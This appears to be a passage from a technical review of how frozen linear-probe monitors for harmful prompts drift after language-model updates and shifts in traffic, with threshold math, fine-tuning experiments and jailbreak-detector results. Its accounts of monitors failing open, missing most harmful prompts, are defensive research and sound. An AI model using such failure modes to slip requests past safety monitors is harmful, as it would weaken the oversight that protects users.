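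A second anonymous paper, *The base case* (2026), is much closer to a replication. It was submitted to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language-technology conferences, and covers OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, an open model from Switzerland. According to Shire and Kim, it trains probes on the base model and on each later version, and sets each probe's threshold to give 5% false positives on the version the probe was trained on. It then applies each probe and its threshold unchanged to the other versions and to further fine-tunes of the finished model.

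The submission reports that the rankings hold after an update but the threshold drifts. The drift is smaller when the update starts from a post-trained model than from a base model. Both findings agree with the OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 results, and they come from newer models and a looser target. Operators who add a training stage to an instruct model therefore have some reason to expect the threshold to move only slightly, though the Mistral-Instruct release shows that this isn't true of every new version of an instruct model.

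### A 5% target

With the threshold set for 5% false positives, six of the 18 cells failed, compared with eleven at the 1% target. Five failed closed, and the Mistral-Instruct release again failed open. The five cells that failed only at the 1% target had ratios between 2.1 and 3.2. At 5%, their ratios were between 1.6 and 1.8, below the cut-off of 2, though their false-positive rates still rose considerably.

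A looser target should usually give smaller ratios, because it puts the threshold closer to the bulk of the benign scores. In the earlier Gaussian example, the shift that raised a 1% false-positive rate ninefold raises a 5% rate to 26%, about five times as high.

In absolute numbers, though, the looser threshold can add more false alarms. The update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B adds about two false alarms per 100 benign prompts at the 1% target and about four at the 5% target, but only the increase at the 1% target counts as a failure. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign Aegis prompts flags about a quarter of them.

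With a 5% target, six of the seven Aegis updates (all except Qwen2.5) failed the stricter test, producing an error reliably larger than the one the threshold already had. Only two did with a 1% target. Part of the reason is that the 5% threshold's error on the old model varied less than half as much between redraws. Shire and Kim found that this didn't explain the whole difference, and they don't know what does. An operator can't assume that a looser target makes a reused probe safe.

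### Safe prompts that sound harmful

An average over benign prompts can hide what happens to people who ask harmless questions in alarming words. XSTest, a public test set, has 250 safe prompts of this kind, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Shire and Kim ran XSTest on most of their updated models, keeping the probes and thresholds frozen.

After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts 13.5 times as often at the chosen layer. At a somewhat deeper layer, the share of safe prompts it flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0%, and the share of unsafe prompts rose from 41.7% to 90.1%. Flags on safe prompts rose 6.2-fold after Gemma-2's update and 1.25-fold after Qwen2.5's.

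Some updates raised false positives only a little on ordinary benign prompts but more than doubled them on XSTest's safe prompts, which sound harmful. Between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, two small Microsoft models, false positives rose by 17% on WildGuardMix and by a factor of 2.2 on XSTest, while detection on WildGuardMix rose by one point. Between the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 instruct models, false positives rose by 3% on WildGuardMix and by a factor of 2.4 on XSTest, although a change in the model's default instructions may have contributed. An operator would notice this problem only if the stored benign prompts included some that sound harmful.

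The Mistral-Instruct release that failed open also lost detection on XSTest, so the loss isn't specific to WildGuardMix. The share of unsafe prompts flagged fell from 47.3% to 16.1%, and flags on safe prompts fell to about a quarter of their old number. In the later OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 stages, flags on safe prompts changed by at most 14%.

### How far the direction of failure generalises

The ten-to-one split between false alarms and misses is not strong evidence that updates cause false alarms rather than misses, because it comes mostly from the first phase, where eight of nine cells failed closed. In the second phase, only two of nine did. The phases differ in the kind of update, the input format and partly the dataset, and Shire and Kim point out that their design can't separate these explanations.

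The two phases also differed in how the updates were chosen. No written rule for choosing the first-phase updates survives, but the second-phase updates were chosen by a registered rule before any of their evaluation scores existed. The second phase is therefore the better guide to how often a frozen threshold fails, even though its failure rate, three cells in nine, is lower.

It is also closer to how companies use probes, because a company that screens chatbot requests already runs an instruct model and will usually update to another one. Four of the 16 updates are releases of this kind. Two stayed within bounds, one failed closed with a ratio of 2.3, and one failed open with a ratio of 0.055. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but with one failure in each direction, such a company has no reason to expect false alarms rather than misses.

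The direction also depends on where in the prompt the probe reads. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, just before the model begins its answer, instead of averaging over the user's message. With these probes, no cell failed closed and three failed open:

| Update | Ratio when averaging over the message | Ratio at the last position |
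|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 0.495 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 0.53 |

With these probes, the Llama release fails open instead of closed, though only just, and the OLMo-2 step produces about half as many false positives instead of almost six times as many. The researchers chose the layer and the penalty again for these probes, so the reading position may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the same update to the same model can cause many more false alarms in one monitor and more misses in another.

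*Represented but misread* (2026) helps explain why the last position is less stable. It compared base and post-trained versions of six model families, using probes that distinguish texts by authorship. The probes carried over between versions almost unchanged at the positions of the text itself, but only partly at the last position, where the model forms its answer. In four families, post-training also made authorship harder to read at the last position on at least one set of texts, even for probes trained and tested on the same version.

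That study measured how well probes separate classes, not where a threshold falls, but Shire and Kim's figures are consistent with it. At the OLMo-2 SFT stage, AUROC fell by 0.048 for probes that read the last position and rose by 0.003 for probes that averaged over the message. The update therefore damaged the last-position probes' ability to separate classes as well as their threshold.

The study is also limited to open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters, so it has no data on models of the size that large AI companies deploy. Five of the 16 updates changed the model's configuration along with its weights. For four cells, including the one with the largest rise, Shire and Kim lack complete records of which type of chip produced the activations, although their hardware check suggests that this matters little.

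## How fine-tuning moves a probe's scores

A linear probe measures activations along a single direction, set by its weight vector *w*. Fine-tuning can also move activations in thousands of directions perpendicular to *w* without affecting the score. A large change in activations can therefore leave all of the probe's decisions the same, while a smaller change along *w* can cause many more false alarms.

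### From a change in activations to a change in score

Suppose an update adds Δh to a prompt's activation vector *h*. The frozen probe still subtracts the old means and adds the old intercept, so both cancel out when we compare the new score with the old one. The change in score is

Δs = w·d, with d = Δh/sd,

where sd is the list of standard deviations from the old model, and each entry of Δh is divided by its own standard deviation. In terms of lengths and angles,

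Δs = |w| |d| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between *d* and *w*. If the shift is perpendicular to *w*, the cosine is 0 and the score stays the same, however long the shift is.

The toy probe from earlier has *w* = (2, 1) and standard deviations (2, 1). When the first activation rose from 5.0 to 6.0, *d* was (0.5, 0) and the score rose by 1. If the second activation also falls from 0.5 to −0.5, *d* is (0.5, −1) and w·d = 1 − 1 = 0. The activations have moved more than twice as far as before, but the score hasn't changed.

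In a real model, almost every shift is nearly perpendicular to *w* because the activations have so many dimensions. Shire and Kim calculated that a random direction among the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral-7B's activations has an average absolute cosine of about 0.012 with *w*, which corresponds to an angle of 89.3 degrees. But a long shift can still move scores by a lot, even if its cosine with *w* is small.

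### Fine-tuning one model on general and safety data

Shire and Kim tested this by fine-tuning the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model on three public datasets. Alpaca contains general instructions with answers, while HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF are meant to make a model's answers safer. They fine-tuned for 25, 100 or 400 steps using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then ran the frozen probe on Aegis prompts.

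The table shows how far the average benign activation moved at the probe's layer, in units of the old model's standard deviations. Multiplying the length of this move by its cosine with *w* gives the shift along *w*, the only part that affects the score.

| Dataset | Steps | Length of shift | Cosine with *w* | Shift along *w* | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.0013 | −0.04 | +3.9 points |
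| Alpaca | 100 | 17.5 | −0.0014 | −0.02 | +3.4 points |
| Alpaca | 400 | 16.1 | −0.0030 | −0.05 | +2.9 points |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 59.0 | 0.0592 | 3.5 | +37.5 points |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 27.2 | 0.0486 | 1.3 | +22.0 points |
| HH-harmless | 400 | 23.3 | 0.0565 | 1.3 | +21.3 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | 0.0408 | 2.1 | +27.4 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 22.3 | 0.0352 | 0.8 | +10.5 points |
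| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 25.1 | 0.0460 | 1.2 | +19.0 points |

The benign activations moved slightly further after 25 steps on Alpaca than after 100 steps on HH-harmless. Yet detection rose by only 4 points with Alpaca, compared with 22 with HH-harmless, because the Alpaca shift was almost exactly perpendicular to *w*. Among the six safety runs, a larger shift along *w* always came with a larger rise in detection. Ranking those runs by the length of the shift alone gives a different order.

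Even the safety shifts were within about 3.5 degrees of perpendicular to *w*. They were still better aligned with it than at least 93% of random directions would be, whereas the Alpaca shifts looked like random directions. Shire and Kim think safety training moved benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, but they call this an interpretation, not a demonstrated cause. The safety shifts were also longer than the Alpaca ones.

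The threshold's error is the logarithm of the ratio between the false-positive rate and its 1% target, taken as an absolute value and averaged over 17 layers. It was 5.4 to 7.0 times as large after safety training as after the same number of steps of general training. The rates themselves differ by more, because the error is logarithmic. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at a typical layer was off target by a factor of about 1.6 with Alpaca, 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF and 14 with HH-harmless. Much of Alpaca's error is probably sampling noise, since only about ten benign prompts determine the threshold.

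The error was largest after 25 steps on all three datasets, although Shire and Kim had predicted that it would not fall as the number of steps rose. The activations had also moved furthest at that point, so later training undid part of the early movement. An operator therefore can't assume that an old threshold is safe to use after a short fine-tune.

By 400 steps, the HH-harmless training conversations had included 763 of the prompts set aside for training and testing the probe. These made up about 8% of the benign prompts and 6% of the harmful test prompts. When the researchers removed the overlapping prompts, HH-harmless still did more damage than Alpaca at every step count. PKU-SafeRLHF had no such overlap, so its comparison with Alpaca avoids this problem. All nine runs used the same base model and random seed, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

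### A large rotation can leave the scores alone

Researchers often compare two models by fitting a probe to each and measuring the angle between the two weight vectors. A large angle doesn't imply that the old probe has stopped working.

Suppose harmful and benign prompts differ by 3 standard deviations in one entry of the activation vector and not at all in a second entry, and the two entries vary independently. The best probe uses only the first entry. An update then adds an equal difference in the second entry and leaves the first unchanged. The best new probe weights both entries equally, so its direction is 45 degrees from the old one. But the old probe gives every prompt the same score as before, so its ranking and operating point are unchanged. Its AUROC stays at 0.983, while the new probe's would be 0.999 because it also uses the difference in the second entry.

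Experiments on real models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) likewise showed that this angle poorly predicts whether an old probe still works. A rotation can also make an old probe perform much worse if the signal leaves the direction the probe measures. Duan found that retraining on the updated activations recovered most of the AUROC that frozen probes had lost, so in those cases the signal had moved but not disappeared.

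### Shifts, changes of spread and differences between classes

Since an update moves some prompts' scores further than others, the operating point depends on how these movements change the average score in each class, how widely the scores spread around it, and whether harmful and benign scores move alike. If benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate at threshold *T* is

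1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ).

With μ = 0, σ = 1 and T = 2.326, this gives the 1% rate of the running example. That rate doubles if the benign mean rises by only 0.27 or the spread widens by 13%. It halves if the mean falls by 0.25 or the spread narrows by 10%. At a 5% target, the rate doubles if the mean rises by 0.36 or the spread widens by 28%.

These changes are too small to affect AUROC much, even when only one class's scores change. If benign scores rose by 0.27 and harmful scores stayed the same, AUROC would fall from 0.983 to 0.973, but the number of false alarms would double.

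The effects of changes in mean and spread on the false-positive rate can also cancel out at one threshold but not at another. This may have happened in the update from Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where false positives hardly changed at the 1% target but fell by 30% at the 5% target. If the scores were normally distributed, a downward shift alone that caused the 30% fall would also have cut the 1% rate by 37%. A lower mean and a wider spread would explain both figures, though a change in the shape of the distribution could too.

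Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in a way that is partly shared by all prompts and partly specific to each prompt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that, after a model is trained on a narrow topic, the change in its activations carries information about that topic even on unrelated text. The shared shift changes the probe's mean score if it has any component along *w*. Activations shift much further on prompts from the training topic. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that, in models fine-tuned on the word game Taboo, activations shifted roughly three to five times as far on prompts from the game as on neutral ones.

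The effect of instruction training on activations also depends on the kind of text. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their activations were similar on web text but diverged in the later layers on instructions. A test on web text could therefore miss a shift that affects the requests a monitor screens.

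When movement varies between prompts, the spread of the scores changes as well. The new variance is

σ₁² = σ₀² + 2 Cov(s, Δs) + Var(Δs).

Scores spread out if high-scoring prompts rise more than low-scoring ones, which makes the covariance positive and can leave the ranking intact. They also spread out if they move up and down at random, which scrambles the ranking. In the running example, random movement that widened both classes by 20% would lower AUROC from 0.983 to 0.961. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in the updates that Shire and Kim measured, so random movement can explain little of the widening there, unless the gap between the classes grew enough to offset the drop in AUROC.

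An update may also change the activations of harmful prompts differently from those of benign ones. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Feature Drift* using sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation as a mix of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, they listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, and only five features appeared on both lists.

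The new features affected the model's behaviour. When Galichin and colleagues combined the chat model's 64 features into a single direction and removed it from the model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's features lowered the share only to about 70%. Instruction training had therefore changed how the model represents harmful requests in particular.

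If a frozen probe's weight vector has a component along such features, the update moves harmful scores relative to benign ones, and AUROC changes. Whether AUROC rises or falls depends on the sign of the weights. Galichin and colleagues took their activations from the last position before the answer, which may help explain why OLMo-2's first training step weakened Shire and Kim's last-position probes but not those that averaged over the message.

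### When activations grow or shrink

An update can also change the length, or norm, of the activation vectors. Multiplying every entry of a vector by the same factor *a* changes its norm but not its direction, and we can calculate the exact effect on the probe's score.

Start by collecting the fixed parts of the score into one constant:

s = w·(h/sd) + c, with c = b − w·(m/sd),

where *m* is the list of old means. The constant *c* is the score the probe would give to an activation vector of zeros. Replacing *h* with *ah* multiplies only the first term, which equals s − c. The new score is therefore

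s′ = a(s − c) + c.

For any positive *a* and fixed *c*, this is a strictly increasing function of *s*, so the ranking and AUROC stay the same. But unless *a* = 1, every score except one equal to *c* moves. A prompt now reaches the threshold *T* only if its old score was at least *c* + (*T* − *c*)/*a*.

In the running example with c = 0 and a = 0.7, a prompt now needs an old score of 2.326/0.7 = 3.32 to reach the threshold. Detection falls from 75% to 37%, and the false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.04%. Lowering every score by 1 would have almost exactly the same effect.

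The result depends heavily on *c*. The table uses the same score distributions and threshold, and AUROC is 0.983 in every row.

| *c* | Change in norm | False positives | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% smaller | 0.04% | 37% |
| 0 | 30% larger | 3.7% | 89% |
| −4 | 30% smaller | almost 0% | 2% |
| −4 | 30% larger | 19% | 98% |
| 4 | 30% smaller | 5.4% | 92% |
| 4 | 30% larger | 0.33% | 61% |

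Smaller activations lead to fewer flags if *c* is below the threshold and more flags if it is above. The effect is larger the further *c* is from the threshold. The value of −4 comes from the toy probe. A developer can calculate *c* from the probe's stored parameters without running either model.

Such a change may barely affect the model's own behavior. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) explains that modern language models rescale activations to a standard size at the boundaries between layers. A probe that uses the raw activations skips this rescaling, so the change can shift its scores.

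In published measurements, fine-tuning sometimes increases activation norms, sometimes decreases them, and sometimes hardly changes them. In *PRISM*, Lin and Sun (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and measured the norms of the activations that enter its final prediction step. The norms increased after training on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, but decreased on two sets of general-knowledge questions after training on BBQ, a test of social bias.

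Lin and Sun also derived a formula that divides the average squared change in activations into a part due to size and a part due to shape:

average |h_new − h_old|² = (ρ_new − ρ_old)² + 2 ρ_new ρ_old (1 − Ω).

Here ρ is the root-mean-square norm, and Ω measures how closely the old and new activations match apart from their size, where 1 is a perfect match. If ρ falls from 100 to 90 and Ω is 0.95, the size part is 100 and the shape part is 900. In their LoRA runs, too, most of the change was in shape. But neither part measures how much of the movement was along a probe's weight vector.

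Other evidence points to small changes. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), which studies reward models (models that rate answers), a control fine-tune lowered the average final-layer norm on harmful examples by about 0.5%, from 146.4 to 145.6. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* found that norms varied slightly more in an instruct model than in its base model. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) measured the largest single entries instead of norms, and found that instruction training of Qwen2.5 changed them mainly in late layers. The probes in Shire and Kim's main results use layers 12 to 18, nearer the middle of their models.

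None of these measurements isolates a change in norm as the cause of a threshold failure. Researchers could test this directly by rescaling the new activations to their old average norm, running the frozen probe again, and measuring how much of the change in the false-positive rate disappears.

Developers could also avoid the problem by dividing each activation vector by its norm before they train the probe. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that this barely reduces accuracy, and that probes given only the norm do little better than chance. Uniform growth or shrinkage of the activations would not affect such a probe's scores, but changes in their direction still could.

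### How much the mean and the spread explain

Shire and Kim tested whether changes in the mean and spread of benign scores are enough to explain the changes in false positives. Their two-moment model takes each benign prompt's old score and converts it to

s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The model then counts how many converted scores reach the old threshold. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, because it keeps the shape of the old scores and only moves and stretches it.

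Suppose the benign mean in the running example rises from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. A prompt that scored 2.0 gets a converted score of 0.3 + 2.0 × 1.2 = 2.7, so the probe now flags it. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4.6%. The higher mean alone would have raised it to 2.1%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%.

The main test covered the nine second-phase updates at seven layers each, or 63 cells. Shire and Kim registered their predictions about the model's accuracy before any evaluation scores existed. The two-moment model came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 cells (90.5%). A simpler version that used only the shift in the mean did so in 46 (73.0%).

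Those percentages are inflated because the false-positive rate barely changed in many of the cells. In 41 of the 63, it changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so a model that always predicted no change would have been right 65% of the time. In the other 22 cells, which are a harder test, the two-moment model succeeded in 17 (77.3%) and the mean alone in 9 (40.9%). In the first phase, the rate moved in 120 of 156 cells. The two-moment model succeeded in 103 of these and the mean alone in 32. The researchers picked out the cells that moved after seeing the results, but the gap between the models is large in both phases.

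So the change in spread matters, although the shift accounts for most of the movement. In a separate test on the seven Aegis updates, Shire and Kim replaced the probe's stored means and standard deviations with new ones computed on the updated model. Replacing the means alone gave about 76% of the improvement from replacing both. The spread can still matter because correcting three-quarters of a large error can leave the rate off by more than a factor of 1.5.

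The two-moment model explains a change after the fact but doesn't forecast it. It estimates the false-positive rate on a set of benign prompts from the mean and spread of their scores, which requires running those prompts through the new model first. It is also less accurate when scores fall. When Shire and Kim added artificial shifts to the updated scores, the model's estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in only 66% of cells, and every miss involved a downward shift. They suspected that the benign scores had more extreme high values than a normal distribution would, but the data didn't fully support this explanation.

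*Rankings survive, scales drift* (2026), an anonymous submission to ICLR, studies probes that predict when a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, will make a mistake. According to Shire and Kim, the submission finds that post-training mostly adds a constant to the probes' scores, which leaves their ranking unchanged but makes the stated probabilities wrong. When the shift is the same for all inputs, the submission corrects it by re-centring the scores on unlabelled inputs.

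The submission also shows that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can give well-calibrated probabilities after every update. Suppose the average score falls. The new model may be making fewer mistakes, in which case the lower scores are right. Or it may be making as many mistakes as before, in which case the scores are too low. Unlabelled scores can look the same in both cases. Correcting a probe for harmful prompts is easier, because an update doesn't change which prompts are harmful. If the scores of prompts already known to be benign go up, the probe's behaviour has changed.

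## Changed base rates and changed inputs

When a developer runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model, any real difference in the scores comes from the model. Score changes on live traffic are harder to interpret because the traffic can change at the same time as the model. Suppose a company fine-tunes its chatbot to write better code and opens the new version to professional programmers. The same prompt now produces different activations. Users also send more prompts about code and fewer about recipes. The base rate, the share of prompts that are harmful, may change too.

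If the monitor flagged 1.7% of traffic before the release and flags 4.7% after it, any one of these changes could explain the rise. Each affects the probe's error rates differently, so an operator needs to know which one happened.

### When only the base rate changes

Suppose the proportions of benign and harmful prompts change, but the model and the kinds of prompts within each class stay the same. The false-positive rate is calculated only over benign prompts and the false-negative rate only over harmful ones, so neither rate changes at a fixed threshold.

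The table applies the rates from the running example, 75% detection and 1% false positives, to one million prompts. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| Base rate | Harmful prompts | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 9,900 | 43% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 37,500 | 12,500 | 9,500 | 80% |
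| 50% | 500,000 | 375,000 | 125,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The probe misses a quarter of the harmful prompts in every row, so when the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, misses rise from 250 to 2,500. Precision also rises, from 7% to 43%, because correct flags become ten times as common while false alarms hardly change. An operator who judged the monitor by its precision would think it had improved, although ten times as many harmful prompts were getting through. The last row has the base rate of a balanced test set, and its precision of 99% is a poor guide to what reviewers will see in production.

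Probability calibration also depends on the base rate. In the running example, when half the prompts are harmful, a prompt that scores exactly at the threshold of 2.326 has a 92% chance of being harmful. That chance falls to 11% if only 1% of prompts are harmful, and to about 1% if only 0.1% are, but the probe's formula still gives 92%.

Whether a change in the base rate moves the best threshold depends on the operator's goal. A threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts remains correct, because it depends only on benign scores. If the goal is instead to minimise total errors weighted by severity, the best threshold depends on the base rate. For example, if a miss is weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag every prompt with at least a 1 in 101 chance of being harmful. A higher base rate raises that chance for every prompt, so more prompts should be flagged.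 In the running example, raising the base rate from 0.1% to 1% lowers the best threshold from 2.27 to 1.50. At 1.50, the probe catches 93% of harmful prompts and flags 6.7% of benign ones.

### Keeping the share of flagged traffic constant

A higher base rate raises the false-negative rate if the operator adjusts the threshold to keep flagging the same share of live traffic. This policy is tempting after an update because it needs no labels and keeps the workload steady for human reviewers or a second classifier.

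In the running example with a 1% base rate, the threshold of 2.326 flags 1.74% of traffic. False alarms make up 0.99 percentage points of this (1% of the 99% that are benign), and correct flags make up 0.75 (75% of the 1% that are harmful). If the base rate rises to 5%, the same threshold flags 4.7%. Getting back to 1.74% requires raising the threshold to 3.41, which reduces detection from 75% to 34% and the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.03%.

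Even a perfect probe could hardly do better under this policy. If 5% of prompts are harmful and the monitor may flag only 1.74% of all prompts, it can catch at most 35% of the harmful ones (1.74/5). The operator would see few signs of trouble, since the number of flags is the same as before and 98% of them are now correct.

Keeping the share of flagged traffic at 1.74% also causes problems when harmful traffic becomes rarer. If the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the threshold has to drop to 2.13, which raises the false-positive rate to 1.7%.

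Shire and Kim measured this effect on their updated models, using a method they call quantile transfer. They found the rank of the old threshold among the old model's scores on 1,000 unlabelled prompts, 1% of them harmful. They then set the new threshold at the same rank among the new model's scores. When the base rate was still 1% after the update, this kept false-positive rates between 0.98 and 1.09 times the target.

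When 5% of the prompts after the update were harmful, the method caught only 20.5% to 22.9% of the harmful prompts on the seven Aegis updates. On WildGuardMix, it caught 31.2% and 32.0% for the two updates also tested there. On the old models, the same probes had caught 37% to 42% on Aegis and about 70% on WildGuardMix. False-positive rates fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target. When 25% of the prompts were harmful, the method caught at most 5.0% of them on Aegis and 6.6% on WildGuardMix.

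These results are close to the maximum possible. Given the old detection rates, the method flags about 1.4% of traffic on Aegis, so at a 5% base rate it could catch at most about 28% of harmful prompts. On WildGuardMix the limit is about 34%. Most of the loss therefore comes from flagging a constant share of traffic, and a better probe would not have avoided it.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

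Statisticians call a pure base-rate change label shift. Write p for probabilities before the change and q for those after it, x for an input and y for its class. The label-shift assumption is

p(x | y) = q(x | y).

If the proportion of harmful to benign prompts changes but the distribution of prompts within each class stays the same, an operator can correct a classifier's probabilities without retraining it.

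The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a prompt is harmful equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such a prompt is among harmful prompts than among benign ones. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, so only the base-rate odds need replacing. If the base rate changes from π to π′,

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

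*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the formula for any number of classes. In the running example, a prompt at the threshold has odds of 11.9 to 1 when the classes are equally common. At a 1% base rate, the formula multiplies these odds by 1/99, which gives odds of 0.12 to 1, or a probability of 11%. The formula multiplies every prompt's odds by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change.

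An operator usually doesn't know the new base rate, but can estimate it from the share of traffic that the monitor flags. That share is π′ × TPR + (1 − π′) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Solving for the base rate gives

π′ = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the monitor now flags 4.7% of traffic, the estimate is (0.047 − 0.01)/(0.75 − 0.01), or 5%.

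Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the probabilities themselves. It starts from the old base rate, corrects every prompt's probability with the formula above, and averages the corrected probabilities to get its next estimate of the base rate. It repeats these steps until the estimate settles.

A small neural network was trained on artificial data with two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, the uncorrected network classified 90.1% of cases correctly. Correction raised this to 93.6% with the repeated method and 93.1% with the method based on flagged shares, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true base rate. The methods estimated the base rate itself less accurately, at 14.7% and 18.1% respectively instead of 10%.

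*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the method based on flagged shares. It proves that the method's estimate approaches the true base rate as the samples grow, even if the classifier is inaccurate or gives poor probabilities. With two classes, the classifier only has to flag members of one class at a higher rate than members of the other.

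Harmful prompts may be too rare for the estimate to be useful, though. Setting a threshold on 1,000 benign prompts leaves a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points in the false-positive rate. The formula divides that error by 0.74, which makes it about 0.4 points in the estimated base rate. If the true base rate is 0.1%, the error is about four times as large as the rate itself.

### Why these corrections fail if the model changed too

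Lipton and colleagues introduce the problem with a pneumonia detector that flags about 0.1% of patients for months and then flags 5% in January. They reason that the patients must have changed, because the detector has not. Their proof also assumes a fixed function from inputs to decisions. If the inputs within each class are distributed as before, the function's error rates on each class do not change, so the operator can reuse the old rates in the formula.

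A model update breaks this condition because it replaces the language model, which together with the probe forms the function that turns a prompt into a decision. If the activations are treated as the input instead, the probe alone is the function and stays fixed, but the label-shift assumption fails because the same harmful prompts now produce different activations.

Shire and Kim's largest case, the Mistral base-to-instruct update, shows how large the resulting error can be. On Aegis, false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and detection from 39.6% to 79.1%. If 1% of traffic is harmful both before and after, the monitor flags about 15.8% of it after the update. With the old rates, the formula gives

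(0.158 − 0.0101) / (0.396 − 0.0101) = 0.38.

The operator would conclude that 38% of traffic was harmful, when the real figure was still 1%. Correcting the probabilities with the 38% estimate would multiply every prompt's odds of being harmful by about 61. If the operator flagged prompts by their corrected probability, this would add many more false alarms to those the update had already caused.

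For the Mistral-Instruct release that failed open, the formula gives an impossible result. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the monitor flags about 0.4% of prompts after the update, and the formula estimates a base rate of about −0.8%. An operator who sees a negative estimate should at least suspect a problem. But software that replaced it with zero would report no harmful traffic while the probe was missing 63% of it.

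A smaller change in the model can lead the formula to a plausible but wrong answer. In the running example, the share of flagged traffic rises from 1.74% to 4.7% if the base rate rises from 1% to 5%, or if the base rate stays at 1% and every score rises by 0.56. The formula estimates a base rate of 5% in both cases. In the first case, 80% of the flags are correct. In the second, only 19% are, because the false-positive rate has risen to 3.8%. As Shire and Kim point out, an operator can't use the share of flagged traffic to distinguish these explanations without knowing the base rate and how detection has changed.

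The formula works again if the operator measures both error rates on the new model. In the Mistral example, the new rates give the correct base rate of 1%. Stored benign prompts are enough to measure the new false-positive rate, but measuring the detection rate requires labelled harmful prompts.

### When the kinds of prompt change

New kinds of prompt can change the error rates even if the model and the base rate stay the same. Suppose 2% of benign prompts are questions in alarming words, and the probe flags 20% of these but only 0.6% of other benign prompts. The overall false-positive rate is about 1%. If alarming-sounding questions grow to 10% of benign prompts, the overall rate rises to about 2.5%, although the probe gives each prompt the same score as before.

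*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such differences matter for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It tested five detectors on each of four chat models, which did not change during the tests. Four of the detectors, including a linear probe, read the model's internal signals, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is.

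The researchers set thresholds for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied those thresholds to benign prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, taken from WildChat and ToxicChat. On WildChat, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. The table shows the results for the linear probe. Detection is the average over twelve families of jailbreaks, first with the Dolly threshold and then with a threshold set for 5% false positives on ToxicChat.

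| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False positives on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

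The linear probe's false-positive rates were about 2.5 to 5 times the target. With 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but every false-positive rate in the table is higher. The high detection rates with the Dolly threshold depended on these extra false positives. With thresholds set on real users' prompts, detection fell by 20 to 36 percentage points.

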